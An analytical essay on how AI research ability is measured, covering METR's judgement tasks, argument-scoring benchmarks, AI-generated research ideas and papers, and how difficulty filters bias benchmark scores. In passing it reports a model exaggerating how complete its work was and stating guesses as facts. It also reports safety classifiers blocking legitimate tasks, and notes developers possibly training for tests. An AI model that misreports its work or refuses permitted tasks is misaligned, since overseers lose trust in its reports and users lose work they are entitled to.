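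Large-scale research rarely gives such quick feedback. OpenRSI, a research collaboration, is preparing a benchmark that includes a task in which agents design an optimiser for language models of six sizes. The smallest model takes 17.6 GPU-hours to train and the largest takes 2,932. InnovationEval's entire budget would be enough to train the largest model once. A researcher has to decide which result from the small models is likely to hold for the large one, and may not discover a mistake for weeks.

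Models may also have learned a task's solution in training. METR wanted a starting point old enough that other agents had not already made the easy improvements, but recent enough that the models it tested had not learned the later records in training. When it tried an older record, it found signs that the models had learned the later ones. InnovationEval had the same problem within months, so a test of rediscovery needs a new paper for each generation of models.

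More fundamentally, the designers of all these tests have already decided what is worth improving and how to measure it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that such evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. A researcher may spend months finding out that the usual measure is misleading, or that a different problem matters more. An agent that lowers the loss in the speedrun gets full credit even if that loss isn't worth lowering.

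The tests are still useful, although the objection is right about what they measure. Much AI research consists of improving measured quantities, such as the computing power needed to reach a given loss or the speed at which a model produces text. A contestant invented the optimiser Muon for the speedrun, and many developers have since adopted it. An agent that could reliably find improvements of that importance would be valuable even if it never chose a research question.

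How much this would speed up AI research depends on how much of the work consists of such tasks. Suppose they take up half of a laboratory's time, and agents make them ten times faster. Research would then take 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% of the original time, making it 1.8 times as fast overall. If the tasks take up only a fifth of the time, the same agents would make research 1.2 times as fast. These figures assume that agents do these tasks alone and don't help with the rest of the work. People and agents often work together, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests this arrangement directly.

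## AI research tasks that need expert judgement to grade

The speedrun's rules define success as using fewer training steps. A researcher starting a new project has no such rule and must decide which question is worth months of work, which experiment would answer it and what the results mean. This skill is usually called research judgement, and evaluators who want to measure it have to ask experts. The experts' verdicts are less exact than a count of training steps and also less favourable to the models.

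### Why a program cannot mark these decisions

Suppose an agent proposes a study of whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The proposal's value depends on what the study would find, what other researchers would do with the finding, and what the people running the study could have done instead. The first two may take years to become clear, and nobody ever observes the third.

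A study can be designed well in many ways, so comparing a design with a stored solution would fail good designs that differ from it. A checklist catches only the mistakes its author thought of, as Epoch AI's test with the overly small token budget showed. When an agent interprets existing data, a program can check the arithmetic but not whether the agent should have distrusted the data.

Some research tasks can be graded against a solution that experts have already found. In Anthropic's internal benchmark CoBench, a model receives the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past moment and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A model grader then compares its diagnosis with theirs. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored below that. This is a clever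 way to test how well a model interprets evidence, but it works only for problems that somebody has noticed and solved, and it can't test whether the model would have noticed them.

METR suspects that ordinary benchmarks leave out much of what makes research difficult. It thinks a significant part of AI research happens with sparser and more expensive feedback than most tests provide, so researchers have to rely on foresight and devise their own ways to tell whether they are making progress. METR has used three tasks that come closer to these conditions.

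### Designing an evaluation

In one task from METR's November 2026 update, a model must design a new AI evaluation, and METR researchers score the design. The task is a sensible choice because METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they know which ideas others have already tried and which would fail in practice. They could also use a good design in their own work.

Accounts of the results seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Some summaries have reworded "borderline above the bar" as "borderline useful".

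Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for instance if it marks a competent proposal that the staff would still not build. The article does not define the bar. The phrase "borderline useful" conflates a grade on METR's scale with a separate judgement about whether anyone would use the design. It is safer to conclude that the designs improved considerably within a year and that METR's staff had not found one they considered useful.

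That is real progress, but its speed is hard to judge. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be measured in hours or percentage points, and a small improvement could cross the bar if earlier designs were already close. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

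### Sunlight

Sunlight tests open-ended research by having an agent investigate a question and write a report. METR (2026) used it to assess Mythos 5.1 before release, along with a test of argument scoring and its version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR had access to the model for ten business days.

Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models on all three tests. It was much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the speedrun. METR still rated it below expert level on Sunlight and argument scoring, which METR says required the most judgement of the tests it used. An Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had the same impression of the model's weaknesses.

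METR's summary gives no scores, number of runs or details of the human comparison, so a reader can't tell whether "subexpert" means slightly or much worse than a specialist, or how much the result would change if METR ran the task again. METR wrote the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. The tests only supplemented the main evidence, which was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and what METR already knew about earlier models.

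In June, METR (2026) saw poor judgement when it gave Claude Mythos 5 an unnamed open-ended research task. The model focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritised the wrong information, although it had completed some software tasks that no public model had solved.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed a similar contrast. A short online summary titled *METR* reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and implement them. Yet the model was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Counting insights would not have revealed these weaknesses. The testers could count them only because they already knew the insights, which a researcher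 working on a new problem does not.

METR's verdicts have stayed fairly stable as the models improved. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can verify, mainly because of the speedrun. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

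Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests whether a model can recognise a good argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) observe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that philosophers rarely agree on conclusions but often agree that a particular objection is strong or irrelevant. The model therefore reads a short text defending a position and rates a critique of that text, without having to say, for example, whether free will exists.

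The rubric has seven parts. Four measure how central the attacked point is to the position, how successfully the critique attacks it, how much of the critique is correct, and how clear the critique is. Two cover irrelevant material and whether the critique keeps to a single issue. The last is an overall rating between 0 and 1.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise includes the claim that her moral beliefs are true. The same experts gave this critique 0.95,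 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. It noted that the premise only describes a belief, but accepted the objection anyway. This was one of its largest mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical, in that the model reached a conclusion without much reasoning.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that is consistently too generous is not penalised, as long as its ratings rise and fall with the experts'.

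Experts' errors limit this score, as they did for GDPval's automatic grader. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge of arguments would score about 85. If each rating is the argument's true quality plus an independent error, a perfect judge's correlation with one expert is the square root of the correlation between two experts. Two experts would then correlate at

0.85² ≈ 0.72

and a second expert who took the test would score around 72, not 85. This is only a rough guide, since some arguments have several ratings and the experts' errors may not be independent.

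The best models may be close to that level. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the researchers' Conceptual Reasoning Index with 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and tests of consistency and decision theory make up 20% each. Even if Opus 5 got full marks on the other two, which would contribute 40 points, it must have scored at least (73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6 = 56 on LMCA. Models' scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to begin saturating in about August 2027.

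METR also found that models were still behind in the autumn. It rated Mythos 5.1 below expert level on LMCA, used the test again to assess Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026), and reported in November that models fell short of human performance. LMCA measures how well models recognise good arguments, which is a smaller achievement than producing them. Cooper and colleagues can also test how well models produce arguments by having one model write a new critique and another rate it, but the index does not yet include those results.

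### Research ideas before and after the work

The best evidence on whether experts can recognise a promising research idea comes from two studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one project proposal each, on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Then 79 specialists wrote 298 reviews of the proposals, without knowing who had written which.

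All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style so that reviewers could not recognise the AI proposals by their prose. On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI proposals seemed slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The result attracted much attention as a sign that AI could already outdo researchers at generating ideas, but there were already reasons for caution. Most of the human writers had thought of their idea on the spot, and they considered it about average for their own work. The system's ideas were also repetitive. Of the 4,000 it generated per topic, only about 200 were distinct. Repetition was still a problem in 2026, when experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biology found that it kept returning to the same design however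 they prompted it.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had researchers carry out the ideas, which hardly any study of this kind had done. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea. The AI system had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Reviewers again rated the work blind.

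Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures, but 43 projects are too few to show that the human ideas were better. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI ideas' ratings fell further because those ideas went to weaker researchers.

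A proposal shows how unusual an idea is, but not whether it works. Reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results, missing comparisons with existing methods and experiments that cost more than they were worth. Reviewers of the proposals had to imagine all of this, and they seem to have judged the AI ideas too generously. Language models are very good at making plans sound plausible, so ratings of unexecuted ideas may be biased in favour of AI as well as noisy, and adding reviewers would reduce only the noise.

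In METR's evaluation-design task, experts found none of the AI's designs useful. If experts tend to overrate AI proposals before anyone has tried them, that verdict is unlikely to be too harsh. A future verdict that a design is excellent would deserve more suspicion until someone has built it and run models on it.

Carrying out research ideas is a much better test of them, but the 43 projects took 100 hours each, or over 4,000 hours of skilled work in total. Agents may soon be able to do the experiments instead, which would save much of that work, but a bad result could then be due to the agent's mistakes rather than a bad idea.

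### AI-written papers in peer review

Scientific conferences already organise expert judgement on a large scale, with researchers reviewing each other's papers and organisers accepting the best. An evaluator can have AI research judged this way by submitting a paper that AI wrote. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented early test, run by the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners.

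Their system proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The researchers gave it the theme of a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), picked three of the papers it produced and submitted them to the workshop unedited. The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

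One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 was above the level the workshop usually accepted. The other two papers did not reach that level. The researchers withdrew the successful paper before publication, as they had agreed in advance.

The result is less impressive than "AI paper passes peer review" suggests. The workshop was for negative and unexpected results, so a failed experiment could still make an acceptable paper, and this paper reported one. Workshops also accept roughly 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conference. The researchers reviewed all three papers themselves and concluded that none met the main conference's standard.

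The selection of papers matters even more. One success in three attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91% if the three papers were typical of the system's output, but people had picked the ones they thought best. If they had picked them from 30 papers, the test would show that people and the system together could produce an acceptable paper. To measure what the system can do alone, the researchers would have to submit a random sample, which would waste a good deal of reviewers' time.

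Later in 2025 the company Intology announced that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted for the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a far more selective venue. People checked the work and helped with figures and formatting. Both systems used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can write now.

### Small panels, shared tastes and imperfect blinding

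LMCA depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Most of the other ratings come from her close colleagues, so a model scores well partly by agreeing with a small group of researchers who have similar interests. To check the raters' consistency, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. The raters agreed with each other much better than models agreed with them. But they work together, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

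The raters agreed less on details. For one critique of a voting system, four raters rated the strength from 0.55 to 0.94, while their overall ratings stayed between 0.27 and 0.35. Some thought the critique attacked a minor point strongly, and others thought it attacked a more important point less strongly. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply strength by centrality when they score models on the separate parts of the rubric.

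Hiding the source is also only partly effective. LMCA's raters don't see who wrote a critique, but it is often obvious when a language model did. In the first version of the dataset, model-written critiques were mostly weak, and long ones by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising the researchers' style without following the argument. Si and colleagues rewrote everything in a uniform style, which helps disguise the prose, but a reviewer may still recognise the sort of idea a model tends to have.

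Reviewers in larger groups disagree more. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and compared which proposals each half placed near the top or bottom. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. At that level of agreement, an average over many proposals can still be informative, but a verdict on a single idea means very little.

Reviewers who agree may still be wrong about which research will matter. In 2014 a leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, had two separate committees review 166 of its submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter. Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers for seven years in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, papers with higher scores tended to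 receive more citations. The reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying excellent ones.

Citations are a crude measure of value, but the pattern is plausible. Reviewers can see serious flaws when they first read a paper, whereas its importance depends on later events. Experts are therefore more trustworthy when they reject an AI's research design as unsound than when they rank two sound designs.

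### When a noisy rating is worth more than an exact score

Whether these weaknesses are a reason to prefer tests that a program can score depends on how closely each kind of score follows what we want to measure. Suppose we could measure the true value of pieces of research. An automatic score has no random error, but its correlation with true value is only 0.3 because it measures something loosely related. A single expert's rating has a lot of random error, but its correlation is 0.5.

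Averaging several experts' grades removes much of their random error, while repeating the automatic score gives the same result. But if a third of the variance in the experts' errors comes from tastes they all share, averaging can't remove that third.

| Number of experts | Correlation with true value, independent errors | Correlation with true value, a third of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
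| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

In this example, the experts' shared taste sets a limit of 0.71, however many of them take part. That is still more than twice as good as the exact score. The numbers are invented, and a better automatic measure or worse experts would reverse the comparison. For example, a stopwatch measures the speed of a training script better than any panel of experts could.

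Exact scores are also easier for developers to train for. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic optimised the training of recent Claude models for tasks similar to its speedrun, which would make the speedrun a poorer guide to general research ability.

Anthropic has already moved away from automatic tests in its own decisions. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated AI research tasks, so it did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. This evidence is very unscientific, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion. But Anthropic could use it to answer whether the model could replace its researchers, which it could no longer do with exact test scores.

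## Whether benchmarks are built around what current models can do

When models outgrow a benchmark, as they outgrew Anthropic's automated research tasks, designers usually write new tasks based on what current models can and cannot do. This can distort scores in either direction. High scores overstate how ready models are for real work if designers choose tasks that suit current models, such as self-contained jobs with complete instructions. Keeping only the tasks that current models fail makes low scores understate what the models can do, and makes later progress look faster than it is.

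A benchmark's tasks can be tidier than real work and also chosen to be hard for current models. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes 480 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting, set in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. The instructions state exactly what the agent must produce, and 422 of the tasks require only a written message. One short task is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places, which is much tidier than most consulting work. The experts who wrote the tasks could also see answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and revise a task until the models failed it. These two distortions do not cancel out, because a score that is too low on tidy tasks is no better a guide to performance on untidy ones.

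### Work that suits the models

According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of the activities that make up people's work, more than any other agent benchmark in the comparison. All the benchmarks together cover 56.5%. Some of the missing activities are presumably physical, so a test of computer work can reasonably leave them out, but a high score doesn't show whether a model can do them.

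Selection also happens within an occupation, when designers replace a job with a version they can check. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional computer work from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an unacceptable task, because there is no objective way to check the result. Reproducing an existing game in a particular program is acceptable, because a script can compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the course of play with the original. But people pay game designers mostly to invent games, which the second task doesn't require. The benchmark's designers hope that high scores will mean that AI can do the underlying professional work, but in game design high scores could mean only that AI is good at copying existing games.

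Choosing tidy tasks may affect the level of the scores more than the trend. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that real work imposes a "messiness tax", which may simply multiply the length of task models can handle by a constant. If the constant were one tenth, a figure chosen only for illustration, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours on clean tasks would have a horizon of 2.7 hours on messy ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months, performance on messy work would lag behind performance on clean work by 3.6 × log₂(10), or about 12 months. METR found that models improved about as fast on its messier tasks, but this supports the idea only for mild messiness.

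### Epoch's argument about calibration

Epoch AI argues in *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* that researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016, most people working on language models did not expect them to do economically useful tasks, so they may have deliberately built benchmarks that were cheap, simple substitutes for such tasks. This plausibly explains the older exam-like tests, but not the shortcomings of GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, whose designers set out to measure paid work.

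Hong and colleagues restated the argument in October 2026 in a form that also applies to newer benchmarks. They write that designers often calibrate benchmarks against the past abilities of AI rather than human performance. A designer who wants to see next year's progress needs tasks on which this year's models score low. The bottom of the scale then depends on this year's models, and the top is solving every task in the set. If a later model scores 90% where earlier ones scored 10%, it is much better than they were at these tasks. But its score doesn't show how it compares with a professional, who might score 60% or 100% on the same tasks.

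Hong and colleagues give two other reasons why benchmark scores have outpaced economic impact: most benchmark tasks are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. Their experiment shows a gap between high benchmark scores and acceptable work, but it does not separate the three causes. Even a benchmark calibrated perfectly against people would mislead if developers trained for it.

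### What a difficulty filter does to a score

A difficulty filter keeps or drops tasks according to how well current models do on them. Suppose a designer has 500 hard tasks and 500 easier ones, and a model has a 20% chance of solving each hard task and an 80% chance of solving each easier one. The model scores 50% on average. The designer runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it fails. These should be about 400 hard tasks and 100 easier ones that the model failed by bad luck.

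The model scores zero on the 500 remaining tasks because the designer removed every task it solved. On a second run, the same model should solve 20% of the 400 hard tasks and 80% of the 100 easier ones, or 80 of each. Its score would rise to 160 ÷ 500 = 32%, although the model has not improved. Now suppose a better model solves 60% of hard tasks and 95% of easier ones.

| | All 1,000 tasks | The 500 tasks kept |
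|---|---|---|
| Old model, run used for the filter | 50% | 0% |
| Old model, second run | 50% | 32% |
| Better model | 77.5% | 67% |

Comparing the first and last rows of the final column gives a rise of 67 points, but 32 of those come from the filter. Even without this error, the score on the filtered tasks more than doubles, from 32% to 67%, while the score on the full set rises by about half. Neither increase directly measures the gain in ability because, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out, a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in ability, or the opposite. But only the score on the full set shows how much of the original work the model can do.

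Running the model more often before filtering makes the choice of tasks more accurate, but doesn't remove the bias from the first score. Suppose the designer makes five attempts at each task and keeps those with at most one success. Nearly all the kept tasks are truly hard. The model averages about 11% on those five attempts, but would score about 21% on a fresh run. To avoid this jump, the designer has to discard the results used for filtering and test the model again.

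Filtering tasks with a model also puts that model at a disadvantage. A second model that also solves half of the original 1,000 tasks, but whose successes are unrelated to the first model's, would solve half of the kept tasks, compared with the first model's 32%. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so the difference would usually be smaller. Still, a new model that wasn't used for filtering may have an unearned advantage over an older one that was. Similarly, if professionals do much better than models on tasks chosen because models fail them, some of that lead comes from how the tasks were chosen.

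### Agents' Last Exam

The admission rules of Agents' Last Exam do not mention what models can do. Experts submit projects they have already completed, often over days or weeks. The work must use the software that professionals would use, take an expert substantial time and produce a result that can be checked. Engineers then turn each accepted project into a runnable task, and other experts review it. The collection has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work, though some tasks still await final review, and the designers planned to release 150. Code does nearly all the scoring. In most tasks, a deliverable scores zero if it fails an initial basic check, such as opening without an error.

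Sun and colleagues take the performance of current agents into account when they divide the public tasks into three overlapping groups. The table compares the best pass rate for each group in their paper with the later result for Claude Opus 5.5 on the leaderboard in *Agents' Last Exam* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped to fund the benchmark.

| Group | Why the tasks are in it | Tasks | Best pass rate in the paper | Claude Opus 5.5 |
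|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | Current agents can partly do them | 67 | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | They cover every field | 55 | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | Most agents fail them completely | 38 | 2.6% | 15.8% |

The best pass rate rose by about two fifths on the tasks chosen for coverage and became six times as high on those that agents had failed. Both figures are accurate, so a developer or a critic can cite whichever suits their case. The coverage group is the best guide to progress across digital work because the designers did not choose its tasks by difficulty.

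Part of the rise in the hardest group came from a model already tested in the paper. Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, passed none of the group's 38 tasks in the paper but three of them on the leaderboard. A filter would produce this rise, but repairs to the tasks or different settings may also be responsible, because Fable 5 did better in the other two groups too. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may not have served the same variant of the model each time.

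The published results of Agents' Last Exam are also easy to confuse. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has an average score of 59.3% with partial credit and a pass rate of 34.2%. OpenAI's announcement of the model gives the 59.3% figure, which readers could mistake for the share of tasks completed. OpenAI's table doesn't label it as a partial score, although it does label another benchmark's result that way.

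Newer results come from a different set of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* uses 122 public tasks. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of them and has a partial-credit score of 73.1%. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passes 47.5%, an improvement of about five points. Comparing that result with GPT-6 Astra's result on the first version would make the improvement look like 13 points.

*Agents' Last Exam* reports an average pass rate of 2.6% on its hardest group of tasks in one version of its abstract and less than 1% in another. The designers probably changed which tasks were in the group or which agents were averaged, so the difference is not evidence that models got better or worse.

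### GDPx: aiming for failure

SemiAnalysis took the opposite approach with GDPx, released in November 2026. The benchmark has 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers. GDPval chose occupations by their economic weight, whereas GDPx covers 11 fields in which SemiAnalysis expects the best models to earn the most, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, finance and AI research. GDPx leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

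Kan and colleagues describe making tasks that models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time. At launch, Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%. If the writers met their target, no model they tested could have scored much above 20%, whatever its ability in the 11 fields. The 12% therefore shows that the writers found hard tasks, but it doesn't measure how much of the valuable work in those fields AI can do.

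In their November update, Kan and colleagues call this difficulty the most notable thing about GDPx, and contrast it with benchmarks on which the best model starts above 50%. Low scores are less unusual than this contrast implies. The Remote Labor Index started at 2.5% before rising to 41.3%, and Snorkel AI lists a test of building financial models in spreadsheets on which the leading agent has a pass rate of 15.8%.

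By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% on GDPx and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. If every task counts equally, the best result had risen from about 25 tasks to about 40 in less than four weeks. Both models are newer than the benchmark, and they also outperform their predecessors on other tests, so much of the rise is probably real. But the example with five attempts per task shows that this kind of filter can nearly double a score on its own. Its effect here depends on whether SemiAnalysis took the launch scores from the same attempts it used to choose the tasks. Running Opus 5.5 again would be an inexpensive way to test for that effect.

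Some failures occur because a model was blocked from attempting the task, however easy it was. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come with safety classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous, and these sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Because a blocked task counts as a failure, it would meet a target of less than 20%, and the task filter could fill these fields with tasks that models are not allowed to do. Kan and colleagues recognise the problem and publish a second ranking without the three fields. They defend both rankings, reasonably, because the first is useful to customers, who care whether a model will do the work, and the second to forecasters, who care whether it could.

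### The task that Epoch removed

Epoch AI's test of its own work began with real tasks and a human standard, but Epoch still filtered the tasks by difficulty. It dropped the basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates basic charting in its daily work.

Removing the chart task hardly changes the average. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it and 65% on the other 11 tasks, its average over 12 equally weighted tasks would have been about 68%. The effect on the pass count matters more. Epoch reported that every deliverable in the October test would have needed rejection or revision, but if the chart task had been included, Fable 5.1 would probably have passed one task in 12.

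If Epoch removed each task as soon as a model could do it, the number of passes would always be near zero, even after AI had taken over most of the organisation's work. The list of removed tasks would then be a better record of automation than the score. Epoch disclosed the removal, so readers can correct for it. If Epoch kept the same tasks, the filter does not explain Hong's later finding that no model met the employee standard in November, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could have passed those tasks.

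### Tasks that are hard because they are unfair

Kan and colleagues complain that many popular benchmarks get their difficulty from tasks that are "downright unfair". An unfair task is one that a competent person would also fail, for example because the instructions omit something or the stored answer is wrong. A designer who keeps only the tasks that a model fails will also keep the unfair ones, and these make up a larger share of the benchmark as models improve. If 50 tasks in a pool of 1,000 are impossible to pass, all 50 will be kept, while fewer of the other 950 will be kept as models learn to pass them.

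| Share of the sound tasks that the model solves | Tasks kept | Broken tasks among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 69 | 72% |

Filtering for tasks that a model fails mostly selects hard tasks when the model is weak, but mostly flawed ones when it is very strong. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, for example, it found serious flaws in most of the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently.

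A low score doesn't prove that a task is difficult. To show that it is, someone with the right expertise has to solve it from the same instructions, or at least explain why the models failed. This is expensive, especially as tasks move beyond what most experts can do in a day. Kan and colleagues say they needed specialist suppliers for this reason. However, those suppliers may have an interest in low scores, because a task that defeats the best models is good advertising for a company that sells such tasks.

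In October 2026 Epoch AI started Benchmark Reviews to provide consistent information on the quality of benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported on eight more benchmarks. Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to reach a verdict on the other four. Epoch picked these eight itself, so they can't be used to estimate how many benchmarks are flawed in general. But since professional evaluators could not assess half of them, someone who sees only the scores in a product announcement has little chance of judging their quality.

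Epoch, which both designs and reviews benchmarks, has had to correct its own FrontierMath. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left their ranking broadly similar. We would expect this if the faulty problems penalised every model about equally. Unfair tasks therefore make it harder to judge how far models still have to go than to decide which model is best.

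### Why designers need some kind of filter

A benchmark cannot show progress if every model scores zero or every model gets full marks. At launch, virtually every model scored exactly zero on the finance and law tasks in GDPx, so those tasks contributed nothing to the ranking. Kan and colleagues later switched them to partial credit to get some information from them.

Test theory gives a rough measure of what is lost between these extremes. Under the usual model, if all the tasks are equally hard and a model solves each with probability p, the information that one task provides about small differences in ability is proportional to

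p × (1 − p)

Under a simple logistic model, the information a task gives about an AI model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.11 at 12% and about 0.01 at 99%. Detecting the same small improvement in ability takes roughly 2.4 times as many tasks at 12% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%. The best tasks for comparing today's models are therefore those that they solve about half the time.

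Tasks with much lower solve rates measure current models less precisely but stay useful for longer. That tradeoff is reasonable when models improve as quickly as they have in 2026, but Kan and colleagues overstate the benefit when they treat a low starting score as the reason GDPx can separate models. They contrast GDPx with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which they call saturated. Yet scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranged from 19.1% to 57.9% in OpenAI's September table, which is close to ideal for telling models apart. GDPx has 206 tasks, so the margin of error for a score of 19.3% is about five points, and GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 2.9 points over Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance.

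Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems. A benchmark that lasts only a year has still ranked that year's models. But the same scores can mislead people who use them to judge how much of a job AI can do, because tasks chosen to distinguish between models are a biased sample of the job.

### Choosing tasks without biasing the result

The most direct remedy is to choose the work before testing any model. In February, Epoch AI proposed picking tasks that people do regularly and checking at intervals how well AI does them. If the tasks are a fair sample of someone's job, a score of 40% is easy to interpret, even if many of the tasks are too easy or too hard to help much in comparing two models. Agents' Last Exam collects its projects in a fairly similar way, except that it requires a checkable result.

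The objection to a representative sample is its cost. Sun and colleagues report that a single attempt by a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average, and expert grading costs far more, so nobody wants to spend most of the budget on tasks that every model passes. But the designer doesn't have to run them all. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the designer could keep the 500 that the model failed and a random 50 of the 500 that it solved, counting each of the 50 ten times. On a second run, the model should solve 32% of the first group and 68% of the second, which average to 50%, its true score on the full set. For the better model, the two figures are 67% and 88%, and the average is again correct at 77.5%. The added 50 tasks make the test only a tenth larger than the 500 failed tasks alone, and they let the designer make an unbiased estimate of the score on the full set.

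If skilled professionals pass nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, the tasks are fair and models' failures on them reflect a real weakness. A human standard also fixes the top of the scale, which is why Epoch defined 100% as work it would accept from its staff. But comparing models with people can't make up for a biased choice of tasks. A designer could get almost any gap between the two by picking tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse.

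Keeping solved tasks in a benchmark preserves the record of what has changed. But published tasks leak into training data, which is a good reason to retire some of them, and Agents' Last Exam replaces part of its public set about every six months. Designers can preserve some of the record by running several models on both the old and the new tasks. The pass rates of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are five and eight points higher, respectively, on v1.1 of Agents' Last Exam than on the earlier version, which shows roughly how much easier the new set is.

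The easiest remedy is for designers to publish how they filtered their tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) does part of this for a set of 403 office tasks, most of them for training. It states that the task writers targeted work that strong models could not reliably complete. This filter makes sense for training, because a model learns little from tasks that it always passes. For a benchmark, readers also need to know which models the designer used, how many attempts each one had, whether the published scores come from fresh runs, and how many tasks the designer discarded. Suppose a model scores 12% on 206 tasks, or about 25 of them. Its score on the original collection would have been 16% if the designer had discarded ten tasks that the model could do, and 92% if the designer had discarded 2,000 such tasks.

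## Checking benchmark scores against real work

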